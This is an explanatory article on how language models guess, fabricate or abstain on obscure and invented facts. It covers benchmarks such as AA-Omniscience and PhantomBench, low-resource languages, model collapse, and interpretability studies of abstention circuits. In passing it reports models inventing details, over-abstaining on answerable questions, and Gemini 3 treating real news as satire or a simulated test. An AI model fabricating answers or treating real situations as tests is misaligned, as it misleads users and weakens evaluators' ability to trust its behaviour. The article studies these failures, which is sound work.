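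*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) reports guess rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026). Both sets of results use version 1.1, so the figures are comparable.

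With a guess rate of 59%, a model that got 45% of the questions right would get about 32% wrong, and one that got 65% right would get about 21% wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably closer to the second case, since the firm ranked only Claude Fable 5.2 above it for accuracy.

The October announcement and the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contain enough numbers to calculate the full split for four models. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the net score, and the last two columns are calculated for every model.

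| Model and effort | Net score | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 46 | 68% | 69%* | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 48 | 65%* | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 46 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but they would be very different to use. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 20 more right than Argon and 20 more wrong.

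The best choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 comes first if there is no penalty, and Carbon comes first with the test's own penalty of one point. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, which might suit somebody checking a drug dose, each wrong answer loses nine points. Argon would then score about 29, Carbon about 16, and Fable 5.1 about −130. This is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, because the models were given a general instruction to be confident, and it might have abstained more if it had known about the larger penalty.

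A higher guess rate doesn't always mean a model is worse. Carbon's guess rate is nearly three times Argon's, but out of 100 questions Carbon gives about 10 more right answers and only two or three more wrong ones, which most people would accept. Guess rates also cover a different set of questions for each model, since they leave out everything the model got right. As a model learns more, the questions left over are likely to be the harder ones.

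Models differ widely in how often they guess about obscure facts, which suggests that guessing is not inevitable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed on half the questions it couldn't get right in April, while Argon, also from Google, guessed on 4% of those it couldn't get right in October. The questions changed between the two tests, which makes the exact difference unreliable but is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

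It is less clear whether Argon is good at recognising what it doesn't know or just reluctant to answer. The test counts all abstentions the same, whether or not the model could have answered correctly, so the guess rate can't show whether Argon abstains too often. A tester could measure this by requiring Argon to answer the questions it skipped and counting how many it got right.

Artificial Analysis now also counts guessing in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the total score and avoiding guesses makes up 5%. In the earlier example of two models that each know 60 answers out of 100, the one that abstains on the rest would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing, for a total of 11 out of 15. The guesser would no longer come out ahead, because it would earn 6.4 points for accuracy and none for avoiding guesses. This is close to what Kalai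 and colleagues asked for, although the instruction to be confident has no numerical threshold.

### Places and languages with little text

These figures cover specialist knowledge in English. Jackson and colleagues chose the six subject areas partly because those areas account for 44% of wages in the United States. A low guess rate on questions about American tax law or JavaScript might not carry over to questions about a town in Indonesia.

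Place and language are also separate problems. Asking in English about a Javanese town tests whether the model learned facts about a place that gets little attention online. Asking in Javanese about Paris tests whether it can use well-documented facts in a language it has rarely seen, and asking in Javanese about a Javanese town combines both difficulties. A model might also learn a fact from an Indonesian or Dutch document but fail to produce it when asked in Javanese.

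The amount of text in a language has little to do with how many people speak it. Khanna and Li (2025) point out in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little digital content on the platforms that matter most for training. Icelandic has around 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large digital presence.

Khanna and Li compared two scores for each of 7,613 living languages. "Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard rating of how securely the language passes from one generation to the next. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages), Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives, and the datasets and models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows which languages are less present online than their strength offline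 would suggest.

Khanna and Li call 27% of languages "Invisible Giants", meaning they have above-median vitality but below-median digitality. These languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Indigenous regions of the Americas. Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial history and underinvestment. They object to the usual term "low-resource language" because it makes the shortage of resources sound like a property of the language.

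The name "Invisible Giants" is misleading, however. The abstract describes the group as roughly 2,000 languages with millions of speakers, but only around 400 languages have even one million, so the number of giants must be far smaller. Half of all languages have no more than several thousand speakers, so a fairly small language can have above-median vitality. The broader point about Javanese and similar languages still holds.

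Finding out how models answer questions about poorly documented places requires testing the models. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked more than 20 models for national statistics that the World Bank publishes. Error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. The World Bank publishes the same kinds of numbers for Chad as for Canada, so the difference probably comes from how often other documents repeat each country's numbers.

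Abstention gets worse too, at least in older models. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods of getting models to abstain when they would otherwise be wrong. These methods performed up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore face two problems, because the model has less knowledge to draw on and the methods for getting it to abstain work less well than in English. Performance partly recovered when the model criticised its proposed answer in several related languages before deciding whether to abstain.

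On the other hand, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no correlation between the length-adjusted hallucination rate in a language and the amount of digital text in that language. The study tested six families of open models in 30 languages, with Wikipedia articles as the reference. Models wrote longer answers in high-resource languages, with more hallucinated words in total. The questions covered only subjects with Wikipedia articles, which excludes most of the towns and people that nobody has written about online.

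So it would be unwise to assume that models abstain more where they know less. Feng and colleagues give some reason to think that models don't abstain enough, but the models they tested are now old, and the other two studies measured errors, not abstention. A test like AA-Omniscience, with matched questions about different countries in several languages, would give better evidence than any of these studies. It would also show whether a model like Argon is equally cautious in different languages.

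### When models train on what models wrote

As people publish more text written by models, developers end up training new models on it. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety *model collapse*. Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that this could cause a language to gradually lose its rarer words, grammatical forms and cultural details.

Chance alone is enough to cause some loss. Suppose that one document in a million mentions the founder of a particular newspaper, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. It then writes a million documents, which become the entire training set for the next model. On average one of them will mention the founder, but there may be two, or none. The probability of none is:

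(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If no document mentions the founder, the next model cannot learn the fact. After five rounds of this with no new human writing, about 73% of the facts that started with one mention would be gone, compared with about 4% of those that started with ten.

Real models can lose rare material faster, because common ways of generating text favour likely words. Vanmassenhove describes earlier experiments in which systems translating English into French overused the masculine *président* for "president" relative to the feminine *présidente*. When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on translated output, the feminine plural *présidentes*, the correct word for several women who are presidents, disappeared.

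Vanmassenhove also cites work by Shumailov and colleagues in which low-probability events were the first to vanish under repeated training. This is good evidence that the effect exists in a closed loop, but the evidence that it is removing obscure facts from current chatbots is much weaker. *Losing our Tail, Again* is a position paper, and its clearest example is a word form, *présidentes*. Facts could be more fragile than word forms, because *présidentes* can survive without any particular sentence, while the identity of a newspaper's founder may depend on one or two documents. That is a plausible but untested extension of the experiments.

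Developers also don't throw away human writing with each new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding synthetic data to it. Replacing the data made the models steadily worse, while adding to it avoided collapse. In the example above, the original document about the founder would still be in the training set after five rounds, but it would make up a smaller share. An average measure of quality could also stay high while accuracy on rare facts fell, because those facts contribute so little to the average.

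The languages with the least human text may be the most exposed. Vanmassenhove cites evidence that machine translation already makes up a substantial portion of multilingual web content. If a language has few original pages, a moderate number of translated pages could outnumber them, and the translated pages would mostly describe things that people had already written about in English.

Retraining could also teach a model a false founder's name, which is worse than losing the real one. If a chatbot invents a founder and someone publishes the answer, the next model's training data may contain a specific name where there used to be none. The gap would then be much harder to detect because it would look like a sparsely documented fact.

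### What searching can and cannot fix

Retrieval is often a good remedy for long-tail facts. A model doesn't need to have memorised the energy content of coal coke or the World Bank's figures for Chad if it can open the right table. Reliable sources have published both, and the only problem is that the model didn't learn them well.

The model still has to decide to search and know what to search for. Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge and retrieval support each other, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. They also warn that a model with a poor sense of its own limits may skip a search it needs. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by having the system look up answers about subjects below a certain level of popularity and rely on the model's memory for the rest. This saved effort and avoided some misleading retrieved passages, but it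 requires a measure of popularity for whatever the user asks about.

Retrieval fails when nobody reliable has published the answer. The search might find nothing, or it might find a page about a nearby town, a family tree with no sources, or an article that another chatbot wrote. The model can then build an answer from text that looks relevant, just as it would from its training data. A citation may make that answer look better supported than a guess from memory, even if the cited page is about another place.

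Search engines depend on the same uneven supply of digital text as training data does. A model is more likely to need retrieval for a question about a Javanese town than for one about Paris, but less likely to find anything useful. Translating the query into Indonesian or English could help, but only if someone has put the facts online in those languages.

A search that finds nothing needs to be interpreted as carefully as a gap in an archive. If a town's printing press would rarely have left a trace online, an empty search barely changes the odds that the town had one. A model would be wrong to conclude that there was no press, or to give a likely-sounding year for it. It would do better to say that it found no record, that few records from towns like this one are online, and that the regional archive might have more.

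## Names and terms that do not exist

A tester can't score an answer about who founded an obscure newspaper without finding out who did, and for the rarest facts that may be impossible. Made-up names avoid this problem because an invented newspaper has no founder, so any founder the model names is wrong. A good reply is that the newspaper doesn't seem to exist, or that the model has no information about it.

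Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, applied this idea to 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical, and the other 25,510 are "entities", which here means the names of particular events, works and places. Jung and Gonen made them with a program that works as follows:

1. For terms, it cuts real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
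2. For entities, it separates phrases that recur in many names from rarer, more distinctive words. "Methods in" recurs in conference names, such as the real Computational Methods in Systems Biology. Joining it to "Intelligent Human" gives "Methods in Intelligent Human".
3. It searches for each new name in Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, using four styles of capitalisation. It discards any name that occurs there even once.

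Jung and Gonen then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Every reply that didn't abstain counted as a fabrication.

### When the question assumes the thing is real

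Asking "Where did entermolecule chemistry start?" presupposes that it started somewhere, unlike asking "Does entermolecule chemistry exist?" Across the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set, the fabrication rate averaged 16% for questions about existence, about 22% for dates, about 29% for places and 33% for meaning. The table gives results for smaller samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,200 entities, which they also used to test further models.

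| Fabrication rate | Terms, existence | Terms, meaning | Entities, existence | Entities, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted only 2.8% of invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but explained 35% of them when asked what they meant. This gap disappeared for invented entities, 29% of which it accepted even when asked directly. The reason may be that a made-up film festival looks much like hundreds of real ones, while a blended word like "entermolecule" looks odd enough to be recognized as fake.

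The result for terms is evidence about whether models represent gaps or merely interpolate across them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated entermolecule chemistry as one more branch of chemistry, it should have classified the term as real. It almost never did, which suggests that it had information about the gap but often failed to use it when explaining the term.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) rules out the possibility that the model it tested simply tends to say "no" to any question of the form "Is this real?" The researchers paired each invented entity with a real one of the same type, such as a river with a river. They measured the probability that the model assigned to "real" over "fictional" as the next word, then subtracted the average for invented entities from the average for real ones, which cancels out any general preference for either word. The difference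 was 0.938 out of a possible 1, so the model separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Training on documents that asserted false facts reduced the difference to 0.620. The model's confidence in real things stayed at around 0.95, so the average probability it gave to "real" for invented things must have risen to about a third. A model can evidently get worse at recognising invented things without a matching loss of knowledge about real ones.

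Small changes of wording can also affect whether a model rejects a false claim. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested false claims embedded in questions. A GPT model rejected 84% of them, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. For the GPT and Llama models, the type of phrase that introduced the claim influenced rejection most. The GPT model was more likely to accept a claim after a factive verb such as "realise", which presents what follows as true.

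Some kinds of question also make fabrication more likely or harder to judge. Jung and Gonen found that models struggled more with questions about a term's origin, uses and relation to other terms than with questions about dates and places, perhaps because so many answers sound acceptable. But one of their questions asks for a term's Greek or Latin root, and the parts of "entermolecule" have classical roots. A model could explain those roots correctly without treating the word as real.

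Llama 3.1 8B fabricated on only 1% of date questions about terms, compared with 14% of existence questions. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the terms as nonexistent, because a model can decline to give a date while still treating a term as real, for instance by replying that a concept didn't emerge at any one moment. Jung and Gonen count such replies as a form of abstention in their more detailed classification.

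### Bigger, slower and more specialised models

Larger models sometimes fabricate more than smaller ones when asked about things that don't exist. Among Qwen 3 models, fabrication generally fell as size rose from 1.7 billion parameters to 14 billion, but then jumped at 32 billion, with the rate for questions about where an invented entity was located rising from 16% to 43%. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3, the rate for questions about the meanings of invented terms rose from 26% to 51%.

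Jung and Gonen also report higher fabrication rates for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But the models they compared differ in many other ways, and Gemma 3 12B, which they don't class as a reasoning model, did worst. Other studies have tested more directly how reasoning training affects abstention.

GPT-OSS 20B fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, but the two sets of answers are not comparable. The rates cover only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model ran out of room on about three-quarters of the place questions about terms. Its 44% fabrication rate on those questions covers only the quarter it finished. The unfinished questions may well have been the hard ones, so the lower rate could reflect survivorship bias.

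Specialist training had no consistent effect on fabrication. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated answers to 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model it was compared with, at 76% against 67%. The legal model SaulLM fabricated answers to 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

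Even an abstention can contain fabrications. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 (17% of the full sample) contained something false or non-existent. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 28%. The main fabrication rate doesn't count any of these cases.

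### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen argue that how models treat invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", also indicates how they treat real but rare ones, such as an uncommon disease. This would make the results more important, since few people ask chatbots about invented concepts. The researchers compared invented concepts with rare ones, which occur no more than 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. Across 64 settings (eight models, four kinds of question and two groups of concepts), the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and at 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

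For a given kind of question, models that abstain more on invented names also tend to abstain more on rare ones. This correlation helps developers compare models without collecting thousands of obscure facts, but it doesn't show that the two rates are similar. Suppose four models abstain on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of invented names, but on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, even though every model abstains four times as often on invented names.

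The 64 settings also involve only eight models, so they aren't 64 independent pieces of evidence. Some of the correlation probably comes from a general reluctance to answer, which would raise a model's abstention rate on everything. The weaker correlation with common concepts suggests that reluctance doesn't explain all of it. However, if most models rarely abstain on common concepts, that correlation would be low simply because abstention rates vary little.

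Any answer that describes an invented disease as real is wrong, whereas a description of a rare disease may be correct. A 35% fabrication rate on invented terms therefore does not directly measure how often a model is wrong about rare ones, and a model that abstains on a rare disease may be doing so unnecessarily.

The invented names are also imperfect imitations of real ones. Two people rated samples of real and invented concepts on a five-point scale. Invented entities scored 2.6 for specificity, while rare real ones scored 3.6. The invented conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example, sounds vague. Ratings of real and invented terms did not differ significantly, but the raters barely agreed on which terms were plausible.

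Over-abstention also affects how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common, real ones. Their good results may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline. A fair comparison would score each model on the difference between its abstention rates for invented and real concepts.

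### No matches in two trillion tokens

PhantomBench relies on an argument from silence, since a name counts as non-existent if Dolma never mentions it. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how safe that is. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the generated names happens to belong to something real, and that Dolma would mention 90% of such things. The chance that a name with no matches is real is then:

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001

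That would put about 63 real things among the 62,411. If Dolma mentioned only 30% of real things, the number would rise to about 440, which is still less than 1% of the total. The argument is strong mainly because a random recombination of words is very unlikely to name anything. It is weaker for a plausible local event such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and for anything that got its name after 2023, when Dolma's coverage ends.

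A bigger problem is that a phrase can make sense even if nobody has written it. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", contains the name of a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model that explains the term as inflammation of the skin caused by levamisole has arguably interpreted it sensibly. Whether that is gap-filling depends on whether the model presents the explanation as a reading of the words or as an established diagnosis.

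A term missing from Dolma may also appear in a model's training data, because developers train on different collections and most don't publish them. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B in part of their analysis because its developers trained it on Dolma. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented cities, drugs and diseases. Its researchers checked these against databases and the web, but are more cautious in describing them. They call them deliberately unfamiliar and don't treat them as a direct test of what the training data lacks.

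Even before chatbots existed, some citations in academic papers matched no known publication because of typing errors or incomplete indexes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses that earlier rate as a baseline and attributes only the later excess to hallucination. Similarly, a tester could search Dolma for small festivals that did take place and count how many return no match. For PhantomBench, that measured rate would replace the guesses of 90% and 30%.

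The way researchers select invented names can also make a model seem better at spotting them than it is. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) dropped five entities, four of them made up, because the model couldn't correctly classify them as real or unreal. That is reasonable in a study of how to change a model's beliefs, but results on the remaining 47 made-up names would overstate how well the model spots inventions.

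### Newer models and web search

The strongest model in PhantomBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, and results for newer models are patchy. *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026) asked 17 models for code, including code that depends on plausible things that don't exist. In 18% of the hallucinations, the model wrote ordinary, real code and attached the fictional name to it. Checking for missing software packages wouldn't catch that, and the code might even run.

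The same study found that the models that hallucinated least were more likely to hedge when they did hallucinate, pointing out that something was wrong and then writing the code anyway. The three best models hedged 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest, but the trend across all 17 models was fairly weak.

Anthropic has tested its Claude models on false premises, which need not involve invented names. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its published results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80% for honesty on this test, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no separate section on false premises. But it reports that on factual questions without documents or search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. So it is unclear whether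 the newest models still explain things they would say do not exist.

Jung and Gonen informally observed that web search often helped chatbots abstain, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that searching can still fail for rare terms and in languages other than English. Hospitals and security agencies may not allow searches at all, for privacy or safety reasons.

### Real events dismissed as fiction

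Models can also make the opposite mistake and deny something real. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine *Wired* asked about it within hours, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

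If the question had been about a president captured in 2015, ChatGPT could reasonably have treated a lack of records as evidence that it never happened, because such a famous event would have left many. But that version's training data ended in September 2024, so it would contain no record of a capture in 2026 whether or not one took place.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. The article attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. This is plausible because the company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, but one repeated question can't show how often this happens.

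A model can treat real events as fictional even after finding them through search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives a user's examples of Gemini 3 Pro finding real news from 2026 and describing it in its reasoning as satire, an alternate reality or a simulated test. The user says it still gave a reasonable answer nearly every time. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, another user found that Gemini 3 treated the current date as being in the future and GPT-5 as fictional, although OpenAI had already released it.

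Automated fact-checkers can also reject claims without evidence against them. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), one model dismissed a video of a genuine construction accident because the injury seemed too improbable, and another treated a lack of evidence as proof that a story was false. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives its checking model a rule that a claim the evidence doesn't mention is "insufficient", never "refuted". The researchers warn that without this rule, a simple checker confuses the two and overcounts false claims. The rule is sensible when the evidence is a handful of retrieved pages, but it would also forbid the sound inference about a president captured in 2015.

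These are individual cases and warnings, so they don't show how often models reject real events. A more sceptical model would also not necessarily be safer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model may claim that its knowledge ends earlier than it does and still invent details about events long after its training. To measure both errors, researchers would need to ask a model about real events from after its training and invented events of the same kind, with and without search.

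## Signals of not knowing inside the model

In Jung and Gonen's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro often explained invented terms even though it said they didn't exist when asked. Its answers alone can't confirm that it had an internal signal of the gap. Researchers can look for such a signal directly in open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

As a model processes text, it keeps a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. No single number means much, so researchers rely on three main tools.

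A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. A researcher might collect the hidden states for 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly and 1,000 that it gets wrong, then train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups. But it may not be the information the researcher was looking for. For example, if most of the wrong answers were about history, the probe might only have learned to detect history questions.

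A *sparse autoencoder* breaks each hidden state down into a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers don't specify these features in advance, so they work out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it.

*Causal intervention* means changing the hidden state while the model is running and seeing whether the output changes. The usual method adds a multiple of a feature's direction:

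new state = old state + α × feature direction

If adding an "unknown name" feature makes a model decline to answer questions about a famous person, the feature can affect whether the model answers. Any large enough change might disrupt the model, so researchers also add random features and compare the results.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied these tools to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the names in between.

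For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They then ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, to find features that weren't specific to one type, such as films or cities.

The feature that best marked known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the one that best marked unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Such features were clearest in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often.

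The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined some of them without intervention. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost 100% of the questions for all four types, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer, and in one case led it to invent details about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

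These interventions were very strong, about twice the size of the hidden state. They show that the feature can control abstention, but not that it does so at its normal strength. A separate test gives better evidence that it does. Abstention fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction.

The features came from the base model, but they affected abstention in the chat model. This suggests that chat training connected an existing signal of unfamiliarity to phrases such as "I don't have that information". Teaching a model to abstain may therefore teach it to use this signal, as well as when such phrases sound appropriate.

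The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some of the model's attention heads normally carry facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer will appear. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

However, a model may recognise a village's name without having learned when its hall opened. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately, among questions that a model had answered, for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an older model, had an AUROC of 0.73, so it was informative but far from reliable. In ordinary text, it was active on passages such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A model might have learned this signal from writers describing gaps in what they knew.

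### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from 2024, declines to answer by default and that familiarity with the subject suppresses this default. They traced how features influenced one another as the model processed individual prompts.

The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote that he played pickleball. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

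Whether the model answered depended on a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format seemed to activate. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

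The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

The model couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy, but it made a sensible guess for someone who works on deep learning. Familiarity with his name had apparently switched off its default of declining to answer. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

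If this mechanism is common, the riskiest questions may be about people who are fairly well known. A model can easily recall a very famous person's papers, and it abstains by default when a name is completely unfamiliar. A fairly well-known name can be familiar enough to suppress abstention even though the model never learned the relevant facts well. The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may be another example, although nobody has traced how the models produced them.

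### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model produces its first token. At that point, the model has computed a score for every token it might produce. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then calculated:

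margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 was 3.25. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

The study covered ten open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and three question sets. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Even so, models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

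The averages for each test, calculated from the results for individual models, show that the opposite error was just as common.

| Test | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC | Leaned towards answering an unanswerable question | Leaned towards abstaining on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer, for example because it lies in the future | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
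| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't support an answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the necessary documents is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

On MuSiQue, models rarely leaned towards answering when a document was missing, but they leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the questions they had enough documents to answer. Making them more cautious would have raised that percentage.

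Some of the errors in the fourth column may also not be real errors. In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", and Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This counts as a failure to abstain, but it corrects the question's false presupposition, which is arguably the best response.

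### Which parts of the model push for an answer

The hidden state is a running total to which each part of the model adds something. This allows researchers to split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and from MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately:

margin = constant + contribution of part 1 + contribution of part 2 + …

In one case, Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of +7.94 in favour of answering an unanswerable question. A single MLP contributed +8.27, and everything else added up to −0.33, slightly in favour of abstaining. Switching off that MLP wouldn't necessarily have made the model abstain, because later layers would have received a different hidden state and changed their own contributions.

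Nguyen and colleagues used a method called causal gating to find the parts that matter most:

1. They attached an adjustable gate to each promising part, which could reduce its output by any amount down to zero.
2. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Starting from those settings, they added pressure for every gate to open. If a gate stayed closed, they labelled the part "abstention-promoting".
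4. They went back to the settings from step 2 and added pressure for every gate to close. If a gate stayed open, they labelled the part "commitment-promoting".
5. They ignored parts whose gates simply followed the pressure each time.

The two labelled groups make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit. In the median model, it contained only 5.2% of the attention heads and MLPs.

The parts that promoted answering tended to come earlier. When a model correctly abstained, the running total still favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, then dropped sharply. When a model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then dropped, but not by enough to favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have signals for abstention, but that these arrive late and often fail to overturn the earlier push towards an answer.

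The labels can be misleading. Gating sorts parts by whether they raise the margin more on answerable or unanswerable questions. A part that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled "abstention-promoting", even though it pushes towards answering in both cases.

Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model wrongly tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which it abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing these parts reduced the AUROC by only 0.03, so they seem to affect how readily a model abstains more than how well it separates the two kinds of question.

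Removing the commitment-promoting parts reduced the AUROC by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for random parts. It also made models answer more often, although these parts were supposed to promote answering. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in parts that respond to the presence of an answer. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, signs of familiarity determined whether its default stayed on.

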